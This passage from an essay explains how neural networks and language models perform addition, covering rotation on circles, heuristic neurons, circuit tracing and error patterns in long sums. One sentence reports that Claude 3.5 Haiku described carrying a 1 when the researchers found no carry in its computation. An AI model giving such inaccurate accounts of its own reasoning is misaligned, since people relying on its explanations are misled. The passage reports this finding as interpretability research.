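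Later work disputes whether the Clock and the Pizza differ. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied all the neurons of one frequency together. They found that the neurons in the original Clock network formed the filled disc of midpoints that was thought to distinguish the Pizza. They compared hundreds of trained networks and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes what the two have in common as an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons favours evenly spaced candidates, such as about every fourth number. The right answer is the candidate that all the groups favour.

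This disagreement is about how networks combine the angles. Both sides accept that the networks represent numbers as positions on circles, that the combined position depends on the sum, and that several circles together identify the answer. The number of algorithms depends partly on how similar two procedures must be to count as the same.

### A helix inside language models

These small networks were trained only on addition problems. A language model learns from general text and has to do ordinary addition, where 77 + 59 is 136 and doesn't start again at 100. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues still found in 2024 that language models also represent numbers partly with repeating waves. According to *Close enough?* (2026), slow waves give the approximate size of an answer and fast waves handle remainders.

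In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models of six to eight billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. They found that the representation of a number in GPT-J's early layers has parts that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and a part that changes steadily as the number grows. They added a period of 100, partly because the number system is decimal. A circle combined with steady movement in one direction makes a helix, so they called the structure a generalised helix. It describes each number a with nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for each period T.

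For 36 + 59, adding the angles on each circle gives:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last row is enough to determine the answer, but only if the angle is precise. On that circle, which has period 100, 94 and 96 are only 3.6° from 95, whereas neighbouring numbers on the circle of period 10 are 36° apart. The circle of period 100 shows roughly where the answer is, and the smaller ones fix its last digit. Nothing is carried from the units to the tens. The numbers 36 and 136 fall at the same point on every circle, so something else must distinguish them. It could be the straight part of the helix, or a period of about 200 that Kantamneni and Tegmark noticed in how some neurons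 affect the answer.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave a model a sum, such as 20 + 59, and replaced its internal representation of 20 with the helix's nine-value description of 36. They then measured how much this raised the model's score for 95, the new correct answer. In GPT-J, inserting the real representation of the new number raised the new answer's score by 8.34 on average, while the helix raised it by 7.21 and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order did not work, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain its success. Erasing the helix damaged addition about as much as erasing the number's whole representation.

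They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention copies the two helices to the "=" position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

GPT-J's mistakes also fit this picture better than they fit the school method. When it gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. Numbers that differ by 10 are easy to confuse on the circles, since they share a position on three of the four and are only 36° apart on the last. Forgotten carries could also produce answers that are 10 too low, such as 85 for 36 + 59, but such answers would then be more common when the units add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign of this.

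Circles let a model add more reliably than it could by adding lengths along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's number representations, but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right over 80% of the time. Small position errors matter on a line that has to hold a hundred numbers, and several circles together can correct such errors.

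Kantamneni and Tegmark show that a helix for the sum appears, but not how the model makes it from the helices for the two numbers being added, which is the most important step. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that calculation. When they replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values from their formulas, they recovered about 75% of the performance. The formulas therefore leave out something useful in GPT-J, whereas in the small network replacing the scores with the formula had reduced the error. Their account also fits Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition, less well than the other two, and they think Llama probably uses additional or modified methods. Other researchers attribute such models' arithmetic to many partial rules rather than a single algorithm.

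### Digits, and a code that models share

Levy and Geva (2025) reached a related conclusion in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* by studying errors. They asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers at a time. A system that represents quantities as lengths should mostly make near misses, so when the right answer is 833, it should output 831 or 834 more often than 633. But most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, and when they varied how many numbers the model had to add, about 80% of errors affected a single digit. Memorization can't explain the model's successes, because it solved about half of the problems with seven two-digit numbers, and there are around 10¹⁴ of those.

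They then trained probes to read each digit of a number as a position on a circle of ten. The probes recovered all the digits about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for the number as a whole succeeded less than 1% of the time. In Llama, 375 is a single token, so the digit code does not simply copy how the input splits the number.

Their intervention was less successful. They turned one digit's representation halfway round its circle, so that a model given "375 + 0 =" should answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, and something close to it in about half. That is far better than chance, so the model does use the digit circles, but it may well have other representations too. Errors confined to one digit are evidence against the idea that the model treats quantities as lengths, but they don't prove that it adds by rotation,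 since people make the same kind of error when they rush the school method.

Different models encode numbers in very similar ways. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the Llama, OLMo and Phi families and found the same 63 strongest frequencies in their representations of numbers. A probe trained on one layer of a Llama model could usually read numbers from its other layers, apart from the first and last. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, the researchers pushed its internal activity towards the wave pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Because the researchers supplied the right answer, the result shows only that later layers use this wave pattern to produce the answer, not that the model calculates with it.

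Such similarity is easy to overinterpret. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including simple word representations that do no arithmetic. The peaks even appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because writers favour round numbers. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a probe could usually read a number's last digit from the transformer's representations, and did no better than chance with the LSTM's. Fu and colleagues criticise earlier researchers, including Nanda and colleagues, for inferring from such peaks that a network had learned modular structure. The criticism is right when peaks are the only evidence, but it is much weaker against studies that also removed or replaced the frequencies,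 as Nanda and colleagues did.

### One adder for numbers and months

A language model that has learned a general procedure for addition should be able to use it where no plus sign appears. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Earlier researchers had found that language models represent the months in a circle, which suggested that Llama would answer by moving halfway round it.

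To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues established this by copying part of the model's internal state from one question to another. When they copied the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually output February. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model often output 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Questions with totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both totals mean March. On a circle of twelve, 3 and 15 would be the same point, so the model cannot have been rotating around the months at this stage.

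The method also showed where some mistakes came from. Llama often failed on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. In 63% of the copying tests on questions it had answered wrongly, its internal state still contained the correct total (30 in this example). In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. When Feucht and colleagues switched these neurons off, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead switched off all the other neurons in that layer, accuracy fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, whether the question is about numbers, hours, weekdays or months. Two of the neurons handle parity, whether a number is odd or even, and without them the model gave more probability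 to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

The study also partly explains how a model combines two numbers, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each of these neurons multiplies two readings. In questions about time, for example, one neuron's first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Together they indicate a total that also leaves a remainder of 1. The neurons in a group jointly indicate the right position on their circle, though no single neuron performs the addition.

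Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that the reuse occurs because a model has a limited number of weights, so training favours using the same ones for related tasks. It also calls its account "compelling, but incomplete", because changing the answer by moving the positions on the circles required signals many times stronger than normal. The study covers one model and does not explain how 14 becomes February. But a table of sums could not explain why a result copied from arithmetic works in a question about the calendar.

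### Whether this is a rule

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the small network's procedure a "clever algorithm", and "algorithm" is accurate for that network. The network applies the same few steps to every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in its training data, and almost always gets the right answer. The computation is therefore not content-specific, in Shea's terms.

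Nobody wrote the procedure, but that is a poor reason to deny that it is a rule, since nobody wrote the grammar that children learn from their parents either. Quine's doubt about rules that speakers cannot state has less force here, because a network using the Pizza algorithm should fail at particular differences between the two inputs when only one circle is left, and those failures occurred.

The model's inability to state the procedure matters more, but only for some senses of "rule". None of these studies found an explicit rule. The trigonometric identities describe what the weights do, but the network need not contain a statement of them. So the network isn't guided by a rule in Quine's strict sense. Neither is a pocket calculator, yet people still say that its circuits implement a rule for addition. Rotation in the small network is a rule in the same built-in sense. Fodor and Pylyshyn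 allowed for this sense, which lies between merely fitting a rule and consulting one.

The case is weaker for language models. There is strong evidence that they represent numbers on circles and that addition depends on those circles. But it is less clear that a single procedure then produces the whole answer, because the formulas fail to account for much of GPT-J's performance and fit Llama poorly. The procedure is also narrower than the rule of addition, which applies to numbers of any size. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested sums only up to 99 + 99, and GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100.

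The procedure can still count as intuition, since the model writes no steps before answering 95. The findings so far in GPT-J also match Smolensky's expectation that exact rules would describe an intuitive processor only approximately. In the small network, the rule is such a close approximation that it adds more accurately than the network does.

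## Adding by combining many partial rules

Language models may add by combining many partial rules rather than using a single method, which could explain what the rotation formulas leave out. Each rule, which researchers call a heuristic, favours certain answers for certain inputs and can be wrong.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) made the main case for this view in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without giving them extra training in arithmetic. The prompts were bare problems such as "226−68=", covering all four operations, with numbers from 0 to 300 and answers that fit in a single token.

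They first looked for the circuit. They ran a model on 226−68 and replaced one component's output with its output on an unrelated problem, such as 21+17. The component mattered if this made 158 much less likely or 38 much more likely. In Llama 3 8B, six attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, were enough to carry the two numbers and the operator to the "=" position, although multiplication needed 20. From layer 16 onwards, neurons at that position built up the answer. When the researchers kept this circuit and replaced everything else with its average activity, the model retained 96% of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer.

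Most of the circuit's neurons were unnecessary too. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to that operation.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each important neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Another is active when the result ends in 8. Both are active for 226−68, and together they favour 158, 168 and 178. A further cue, such as that the answer leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3, would single out 158. No neuron rules out the other answers. Each one only adds to the scores:

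score(r) = a₁v₁(r) + a₂v₂(r) + … + aₙvₙ(r)

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i on this problem, and vᵢ(r) is how strongly that neuron promotes the answer r when active. The answer with the highest total is the most likely output.

Other neurons respond to patterns of digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place with a 2 in the units place. Some respond to two equal numbers and, in subtraction, favour the answer 0. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and pass the information on to later layers. The researchers wrote a program to sort the neurons into these types. It counted a neuron as a heuristic if the heuristic covered at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. Of the 3,200 neurons examined for each operation, 91% met this threshold. The researchers chose the list of types and the threshold after inspecting neurons, and the 91% figure depends on both choices.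 It shows that most of the neurons have a recognisable pattern, though a neuron may not do exactly what its label suggests.

Two ablation experiments tested whether the heuristics produce the answers. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type and retested the model on problems it had got right. For addition, accuracy fell to 56% on average when the heuristic applied and to 86% when it didn't. For multiplication, it fell to 80% and 89%. Losing one heuristic often does little harm because several others still favour the right answer.

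In the second experiment, the researchers used each problem's numbers and correct answer to predict which heuristics should apply, then switched off neurons belonging to those heuristics. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. This tests the theory better than the first experiment did, because the labels had to identify the neurons that mattered for each problem.

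### Failures and development

Nikankin and colleagues contrast this method with a genuine algorithm, which should solve every problem of the same kind. Llama 3 8B got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right, but 84% of multiplications. The researchers considered whether it made mistakes because too few heuristics applied to those problems, or because the heuristics that applied pushed too weakly towards the right answer. When they compared 50 successes with 50 failures, the failures had more applicable heuristics on average, which counts against the first explanation. The total push towards the right answer was lower for the failures, as the second explanation predicts, but only slightly, so much about why the model fails on particular problems remains unexplained.

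The older models did far worse. GPT-J got only 23% of additions right, and Pythia got 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found that GPT-J added numbers below 100 correctly 80.5% of the time. Differences in prompting may explain some of that gap, but we would also expect a gap if GPT-J had learned a method that works only for a limited range of numbers.

To see how the heuristics develop, the researchers examined saved copies of Pythia from different stages of its training. The final set of heuristics emerged gradually, and at each stage the neurons that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristics contributed. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced. In Nanda and colleagues' small network,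 by contrast, a general procedure had displaced memorised answers. However, Pythia never became good at addition, so its training is weak evidence about how a more accurate model learns.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for patterns people can recognise, and a model may use others. They also studied only models that can read a number such as 226 as one token. The school method requires separate digits, and a model that receives 226 as 2, 2 and 6 might learn a different method.

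*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma 2 9B, which writes an answer one digit at a time, from left to right. Just before it wrote the hundreds digit, most of the neurons in its later layers were sensitive to the hundreds digits of the two numbers. A smaller group, in a few layers, was sensitive to the tens digits, perhaps to check for a carry, and none was sensitive to the units. Gemma never has to produce a whole three-digit sum in one forward pass, so the findings about Llama may not apply to it.

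### Two paths to 95

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a more orderly combination of heuristics when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". As in the Texas example, they traced features, or patterns of activity, in a simplified replacement for the model. To find out what each feature responds to, they measured its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

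One path through the model estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. Another path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6+9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. A third path has intermediate precision. Of the numbers ending in 5, only 95 is close enough to 92, and the model outputs 95. Nothing in this circuit corresponds to a carried 1, although the model described carrying the 1 when the researchers asked how it got the answer.

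The researchers tested the two paths by reversing the activity of particular features. When they reversed the feature for "ends in 6", the last-digit path failed but the estimate of about 92 remained, and the model confidently output 98. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91. The tens digit stayed the same in both cases. The new last digits are harder to explain. Adding 9 and 9 would give a last digit of 8, but adding 6 and 6 would give 2, not 1. The experiment is good evidence that the paths are separate, but weaker evidence about how the model computes the last digit.

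Why have a feature for "6+9" at all, when the model could simply detect sums that end in 5? Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason, which a smaller sum illustrates. Suppose that a neuron adds a contribution A(x) from the first digit to a contribution B(y) from the second, and becomes active if the total is above zero. For any such neuron:

[A(1) + B(4)] + [A(2) + B(3)] = [A(1) + B(3)] + [A(2) + B(4)]

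The two sides contain the same four terms. If the neuron is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive too. The neuron will then also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. A network of such neurons needs an intermediate step that recognises particular combinations before a later step can group them by their sum. (Neurons that multiply two readings, like those that Feucht and colleagues studied in Llama, can avoid this constraint.) Some of the partial rules may therefore exist because of how neurons work, rather than because the model failed to find a general method.

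Ameisen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model uses "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". Almost no features represent the complete answer until the last few layers.

### The same parts in other settings

Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6+9" feature is also active in text that contains no sums. In one table of astronomical measurements, each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest began at minute 6, so the model had to predict that it would end at minute 45.

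Another example is the academic citation "Polymer, 36, 837", where the next item is the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, and the last two digits of the year come from 36+59. The model predicted 1995 using several of the same features it used for the plain sum, along with others for journals founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced the "6+9" feature with the "9+9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998.

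If the model had memorised a list of citations, the swap would not have had this effect. Nobody asked the model to add, and the citation does not mention 59, so the model must first work out that it should add and which numbers to use. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how it does this.

The features can also supply an intermediate result. In a line of code that multiplies 4+5 by 3, the features for 4+5 make the output 9 more likely, but also help later features produce 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which effect is stronger.

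These are selected cases from one model. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared formats more systematically, giving three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked neurons by their effect on the answer. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and decreased as they included lower-ranked ones. Switching off the shared neurons damaged arithmetic in all three formats, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

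They also took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format. The experiment is less decisive than the percentages suggest, because they copied activity from late in the network, where neurons are already promoting the correct answer, and so may largely have copied the answer itself. It does show that the model uses these neurons' activity in the same way whatever the format.

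The shared neurons do not behave identically in all three formats. In Llama 3 8B, on average, only 30.6% of them fell into exactly the same heuristic families each time, although the families overlapped considerably. The model solved 96.9% of a set of multiplications when they were written as code, 75.4% when they were written as symbols and 65.3% when they were written as word problems. A model with a fully general rule for multiplication should not do so much worse with bare symbols than with code, though it might still misread a word problem.

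### When cues amount to an algorithm

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes research on model arithmetic as divided between evidence for algorithms and evidence for heuristics, but the two are easier to reconcile than this suggests. Suppose a model always gets the last digit of a sum right and always estimates the sum with an error of less than 5. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so only the correct answer can have that last digit and be that close to the estimate. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95, the only number between 87 and 97 that ends in 5.

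A system that met both conditions for every pair of numbers would have an algorithm for addition, even though neither path can add by itself. The school method also has parts that cannot add 36 and 59 on their own, such as the remembered fact that 6+9 is 15. Almost any computation can be divided into simple partial rules, so finding such rules inside a model does not show that it lacks an algorithm. Whether it has one depends on whether the parts together give the right answer every time.

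If the last digit is right but the estimate is off by more than 5, this method should usually give an answer that is wrong by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that about three quarters of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. The estimate must stay within 5 of the true sum even when the sum is several hundred, which is difficult. Cues with longer cycles would help. If a model has a cue for roughly where the sum falls between one multiple of 100 and the next, its estimate of the overall size needs to be accurate only to within about 50.

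These cues serve much the same purpose as the circles of period 10 and 100 in the rotation account, and the Clock procedure also adds up scores that are unreliable on their own. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that the number of groups of candidates a small network needs grows only with the logarithm of the range, so a much larger range requires only a few more groups. Ameisen and colleagues regard the features they found as high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock method. However, repeating waves do not describe the features they also found for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, so rotation seems to describe the same mechanism only partly.

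Feucht and colleagues show how the accounts fit together at the level of single neurons. They identified two parity neurons in Llama. One responds when an even number is added to an odd one. The other responds only when both numbers are even, so it misses other even sums, such as 3+5. This second neuron is one of the 28 that produce the sum together, although on its own it looks like an incomplete heuristic.

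Nikankin and colleagues' ablations measured how often a model was still right, but its wrong answers can be more informative about whether the parts are organised. Baeumel and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on 347+231, which makes 578, and identified the neurons most sensitive to the units digits. They then replaced those neurons' activity with the activity the same neurons had on 261+512, which makes 773. If the neurons handle only the units, the model should now answer 573. Across many such pairs, the intervention produced exactly the predicted answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. A disorganised collection of cues would be unlikely to change one digit and leave the others intact this often.

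They then examined individual neurons in these groups. A neuron that favours even answers belonged to the units group, and one that favours answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are fragments of a digit-by-digit procedure. This was a small study of selected neurons, and the groups were large. A typical group included about 60% of the neurons in a layer. The interventions also worked less often in Llama 3 70B, succeeding 15% to 34% of the time.

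The digit groups do not seem to handle carrying. When the researchers copied the units activity from 347+415, where 7+5 makes 12, into 347+231, the output shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new units digit but not the carried 1, rather than 582. Some other mechanism must adjust the tens. It could be an estimate of the total, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but nobody has shown this in Llama. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) suggests that large models lack a carry algorithm because their training data never required systematic carrying.

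Cues do not always combine so precisely. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. One can answer by adding two differences, one for the numbers and one for the units:

log(110/1.2) + log(1 cm/1 m) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

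The total is negative, so the second length is greater. A model that weighed these two cues exactly would always get the right answer. But the models' accuracy dropped sharply when the quantities were close. In comparisons where the lengths differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the exact difference in length explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one length to the other. Which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76%. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, those two cues give opposite answers.

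Sasaki and colleagues then altered the models' internal representations of the two differences, which shifted the answers in the expected direction. The models seem to use the right information for an exact comparison but combine it too coarsely. They had to answer without written working, and might do better if they could first convert the units in writing. Models weigh partial cues in both this task and addition, but in small sums the cues are usually precise enough to determine the answer.

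### Comparison with mental arithmetic

People also remember facts and have a sense of approximate size. Many adults know the single-digit sums by heart, and Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude 3.5 Haiku has memorised them too. Psychologists disagree about how often adults recall such a sum and how often they count very quickly, since either can feel immediate.

In 1967 the psychologists Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found that people take longer to say which of two digits is larger when the digits are close together, such as 8 and 9. This suggests that people compare digits partly by a sense of their size, rather than only by looking up their order. The similar drop in accuracy that Sasaki and colleagues found for close quantities may have a different cause. If the models had a blurred sense of length, their preferences would depend on how much the two lengths differed, but in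 close comparisons that difference explained almost nothing about their preferences.

People can lose the ability to do exact arithmetic and still be able to approximate. In 1991 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who would accept that 2+2 is 5 but readily rejected 2+2=9. He had lost the exact fact but kept a sense of roughly how large the answer should be. Reversing the feature for "ends in 6" disrupted one of the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a comparable effect, and the model gave a wrong answer of about the right size.

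The more important difference is how the parts combine. Someone adding 36 and 59 mentally might add 30 and 50, then 6 and 9, and then 80 and 15. Another person might add 60 to 36 and take away 1. Both methods go step by step, and the person has to remember an intermediate result. The person can check the answer with a rough estimate afterwards, but neither method needs one. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a rough estimate to calculate the answer, and it works out the last digit in parallel.

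People are also slower with larger numbers. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found a partial parallel in GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model with 44 layers. They converted its internal state after each layer into a prediction of the next token. For sums up to 99, the right answer appeared as early as layer 26 and was typically the top prediction by layers 32 to 34. For larger sums, it appeared around layers 35 to 40 and became the top prediction only at the end. The model may use different methods for easy and hard sums, or the cues for larger sums may take more layers to add up to a clear answer. Either way, it runs through all 44 layers for every sum, so it is no faster on easy ones.

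The way these models add can fairly be called intuitive, if that means judging quickly from learned patterns. The many small influences on each answer also resemble Smolensky's intuitive processor. But "intuitive" can suggest a vague impression, which is misleading for the path that turns 6 and 9 into a final 5, because that path is as definite as an entry in a printed table. The word fits the comparison of 110 cm with 1.2 m much better, because there the models rely on impressions that usually match the right answer but go wrong when they conflict.

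## What errors in long sums show about the rule being followed

A few precise cues can identify the answer to 36 + 59, but this is much harder with fifty-digit numbers. The school method works for numbers of any length because it treats every column the same way. Long sums therefore test whether a model has a general method, and its wrong answers are clues to what it does instead.

### Accuracy and length

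Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, ran this test at Google. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers and asked each model to add each pair and write only the answer. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, all from 2025 or earlier. They graded leniently, passing any response that contained the exact sum as a separate number.

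Every model's accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made some mistakes at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, because it usually wrote a short program to add the numbers. It still made mistakes when it didn't use a program or miscopied the result.

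### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but if the first number shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a misalignment if its first six digits matched a sum in which one number had shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time. In these cases the model seems to add at least six digits correctly, but with the numbers misaligned.

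The other kind, which Bie and colleagues call a close carry error, is a wrong carry from a column that sums to 9 or 10. In 11 + 19, the units sum to 10, so the tens digit should be 3, but a model that misses the carry writes 2. In 10 + 19, the units sum to only 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 3 instead of 2. Carry errors were far more common at these two totals than at any others.

Misalignments and close carries together explained 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while the other two models' errors were mostly misalignments.

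Borderline columns are difficult partly because a model writes its answer from left to right. In 347 + 455, the hundreds digit comes first but depends on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits sum to 9, so they carry only if the units do. The units sum to 12, which makes the answer 802, but a model that looked only one column ahead could not reliably choose between 7 and 8 for the first digit.

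This explanation covers only about half of the close carries in random sums. In the rest, the two digits sum to 8 or 10, so whether the column carries doesn't depend on the columns to its right. A mistake there suggests a less exact process, such as a rough estimate of the column's total that fails near the threshold. Bie and colleagues classified columns by their totals, including any 1 carried in, so their figures do not separate these cases.

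The way a model splits numbers into tokens affects misalignment. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, and any digits left over form a shorter token. It reads 123456789 as 123, 456 and 789, but 1234567890 as 123, 456, 789 and 0. For long numbers, its accuracy rises at every third length, when no digits are left over. Bie and colleagues found the same cycle of three in the misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to group digits in the same way. The Gemini and Gemma models, which read one digit at a time, did not show this cycle, but they misaligned numbers more often overall.

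The rule of addition doesn't involve multiples of three, so the cycle in the errors must come from how models split numbers into tokens. Both numbers in a problem had the same length, so their tokens lined up, and it is still unclear why a short last token should move one of them out of alignment.

### How small slips add up

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of the carry errors. Each risky column, meaning one that sums to 9 or 10, has the same probability p of going wrong, whatever happens in the others. If a sum has n risky columns, the probability that all its carries come out right is:

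(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that p is 0.02. The model then completes 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of sums with ten risky columns without a slip. When the digits are random, about one column in five is risky, so ten risky columns correspond to numbers of about 50 digits. The success rate falls to about 67% at 100 digits and below 2% at 1,000. A model can therefore be nearly perfect on short sums and fail almost all very long ones without getting any worse at individual columns.

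To test this, Bie and colleagues selected problems, typically 75 digits long, with exactly 15 risky columns. They set p to match each model's error rate and counted how many risky columns the model got right before its first slip. The formula predicted these counts closely for some models, especially Gemma 3 27B, although several models slipped less often than predicted at the last risky column. The test shows that slips within a sum are roughly independent, but it does not show that p stays the same as sums get longer, because every problem had 15 risky columns.

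Other evidence suggests that error rates do change with length. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied eight repetitive tasks, including addition, and found that a constant, independent chance of error per token fits the results badly. They treat the model as an ideal algorithm whose attention is slightly off. Small errors build up over the length of the task, c, and the output goes wrong only when they cross a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can go. With two directions, it reduces to:

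accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Accuracy stays almost flat at first and then drops steeply, whereas (1 − p)ⁿ falls from the start.

The full formula fitted most of Raju and Netrapalli's results well, including addition by Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, but it failed completely for addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspected that this model was using different algorithms for different lengths, so they gave it a procedure for splitting the numbers into digits and combining them, and avoided the word "addition" in the prompt. Its accuracy then followed the formula.

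### Where models stand now

Newer models add much longer numbers correctly. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave three of them 20 sums at each of several lengths, with reasoning set to high. They got the following numbers right:

| Digits in each number | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30 and 100 | all | all | all |
| 300 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
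| 1,000 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

In eight of its eleven failures at 1,000 digits, Gemini reached its token limit. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete and looked just like the right ones. They had between 1 and 637 incorrect digits.

These results are not directly comparable with Google's, because Mohsenvand let the models work at length before answering instead of telling them to write just the answer. Working at length makes a large difference. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested Gemini 3 on a mixture of number tasks and found that extended reasoning raised its accuracy on unusually long inputs from 63.4% to 85.0%. Still, a 1,000-digit sum has about 200 risky columns, so if carries were the only source of error, getting 19 out of 20 such sums right would mean a slip at roughly one risky column in 4,000. That estimate is very rough,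 since it rests on 20 sums.

### Plus or quus

Even a model that got every test sum right might not be following the rule of addition. The best-known argument for this is in the philosopher Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, without endorsing it.

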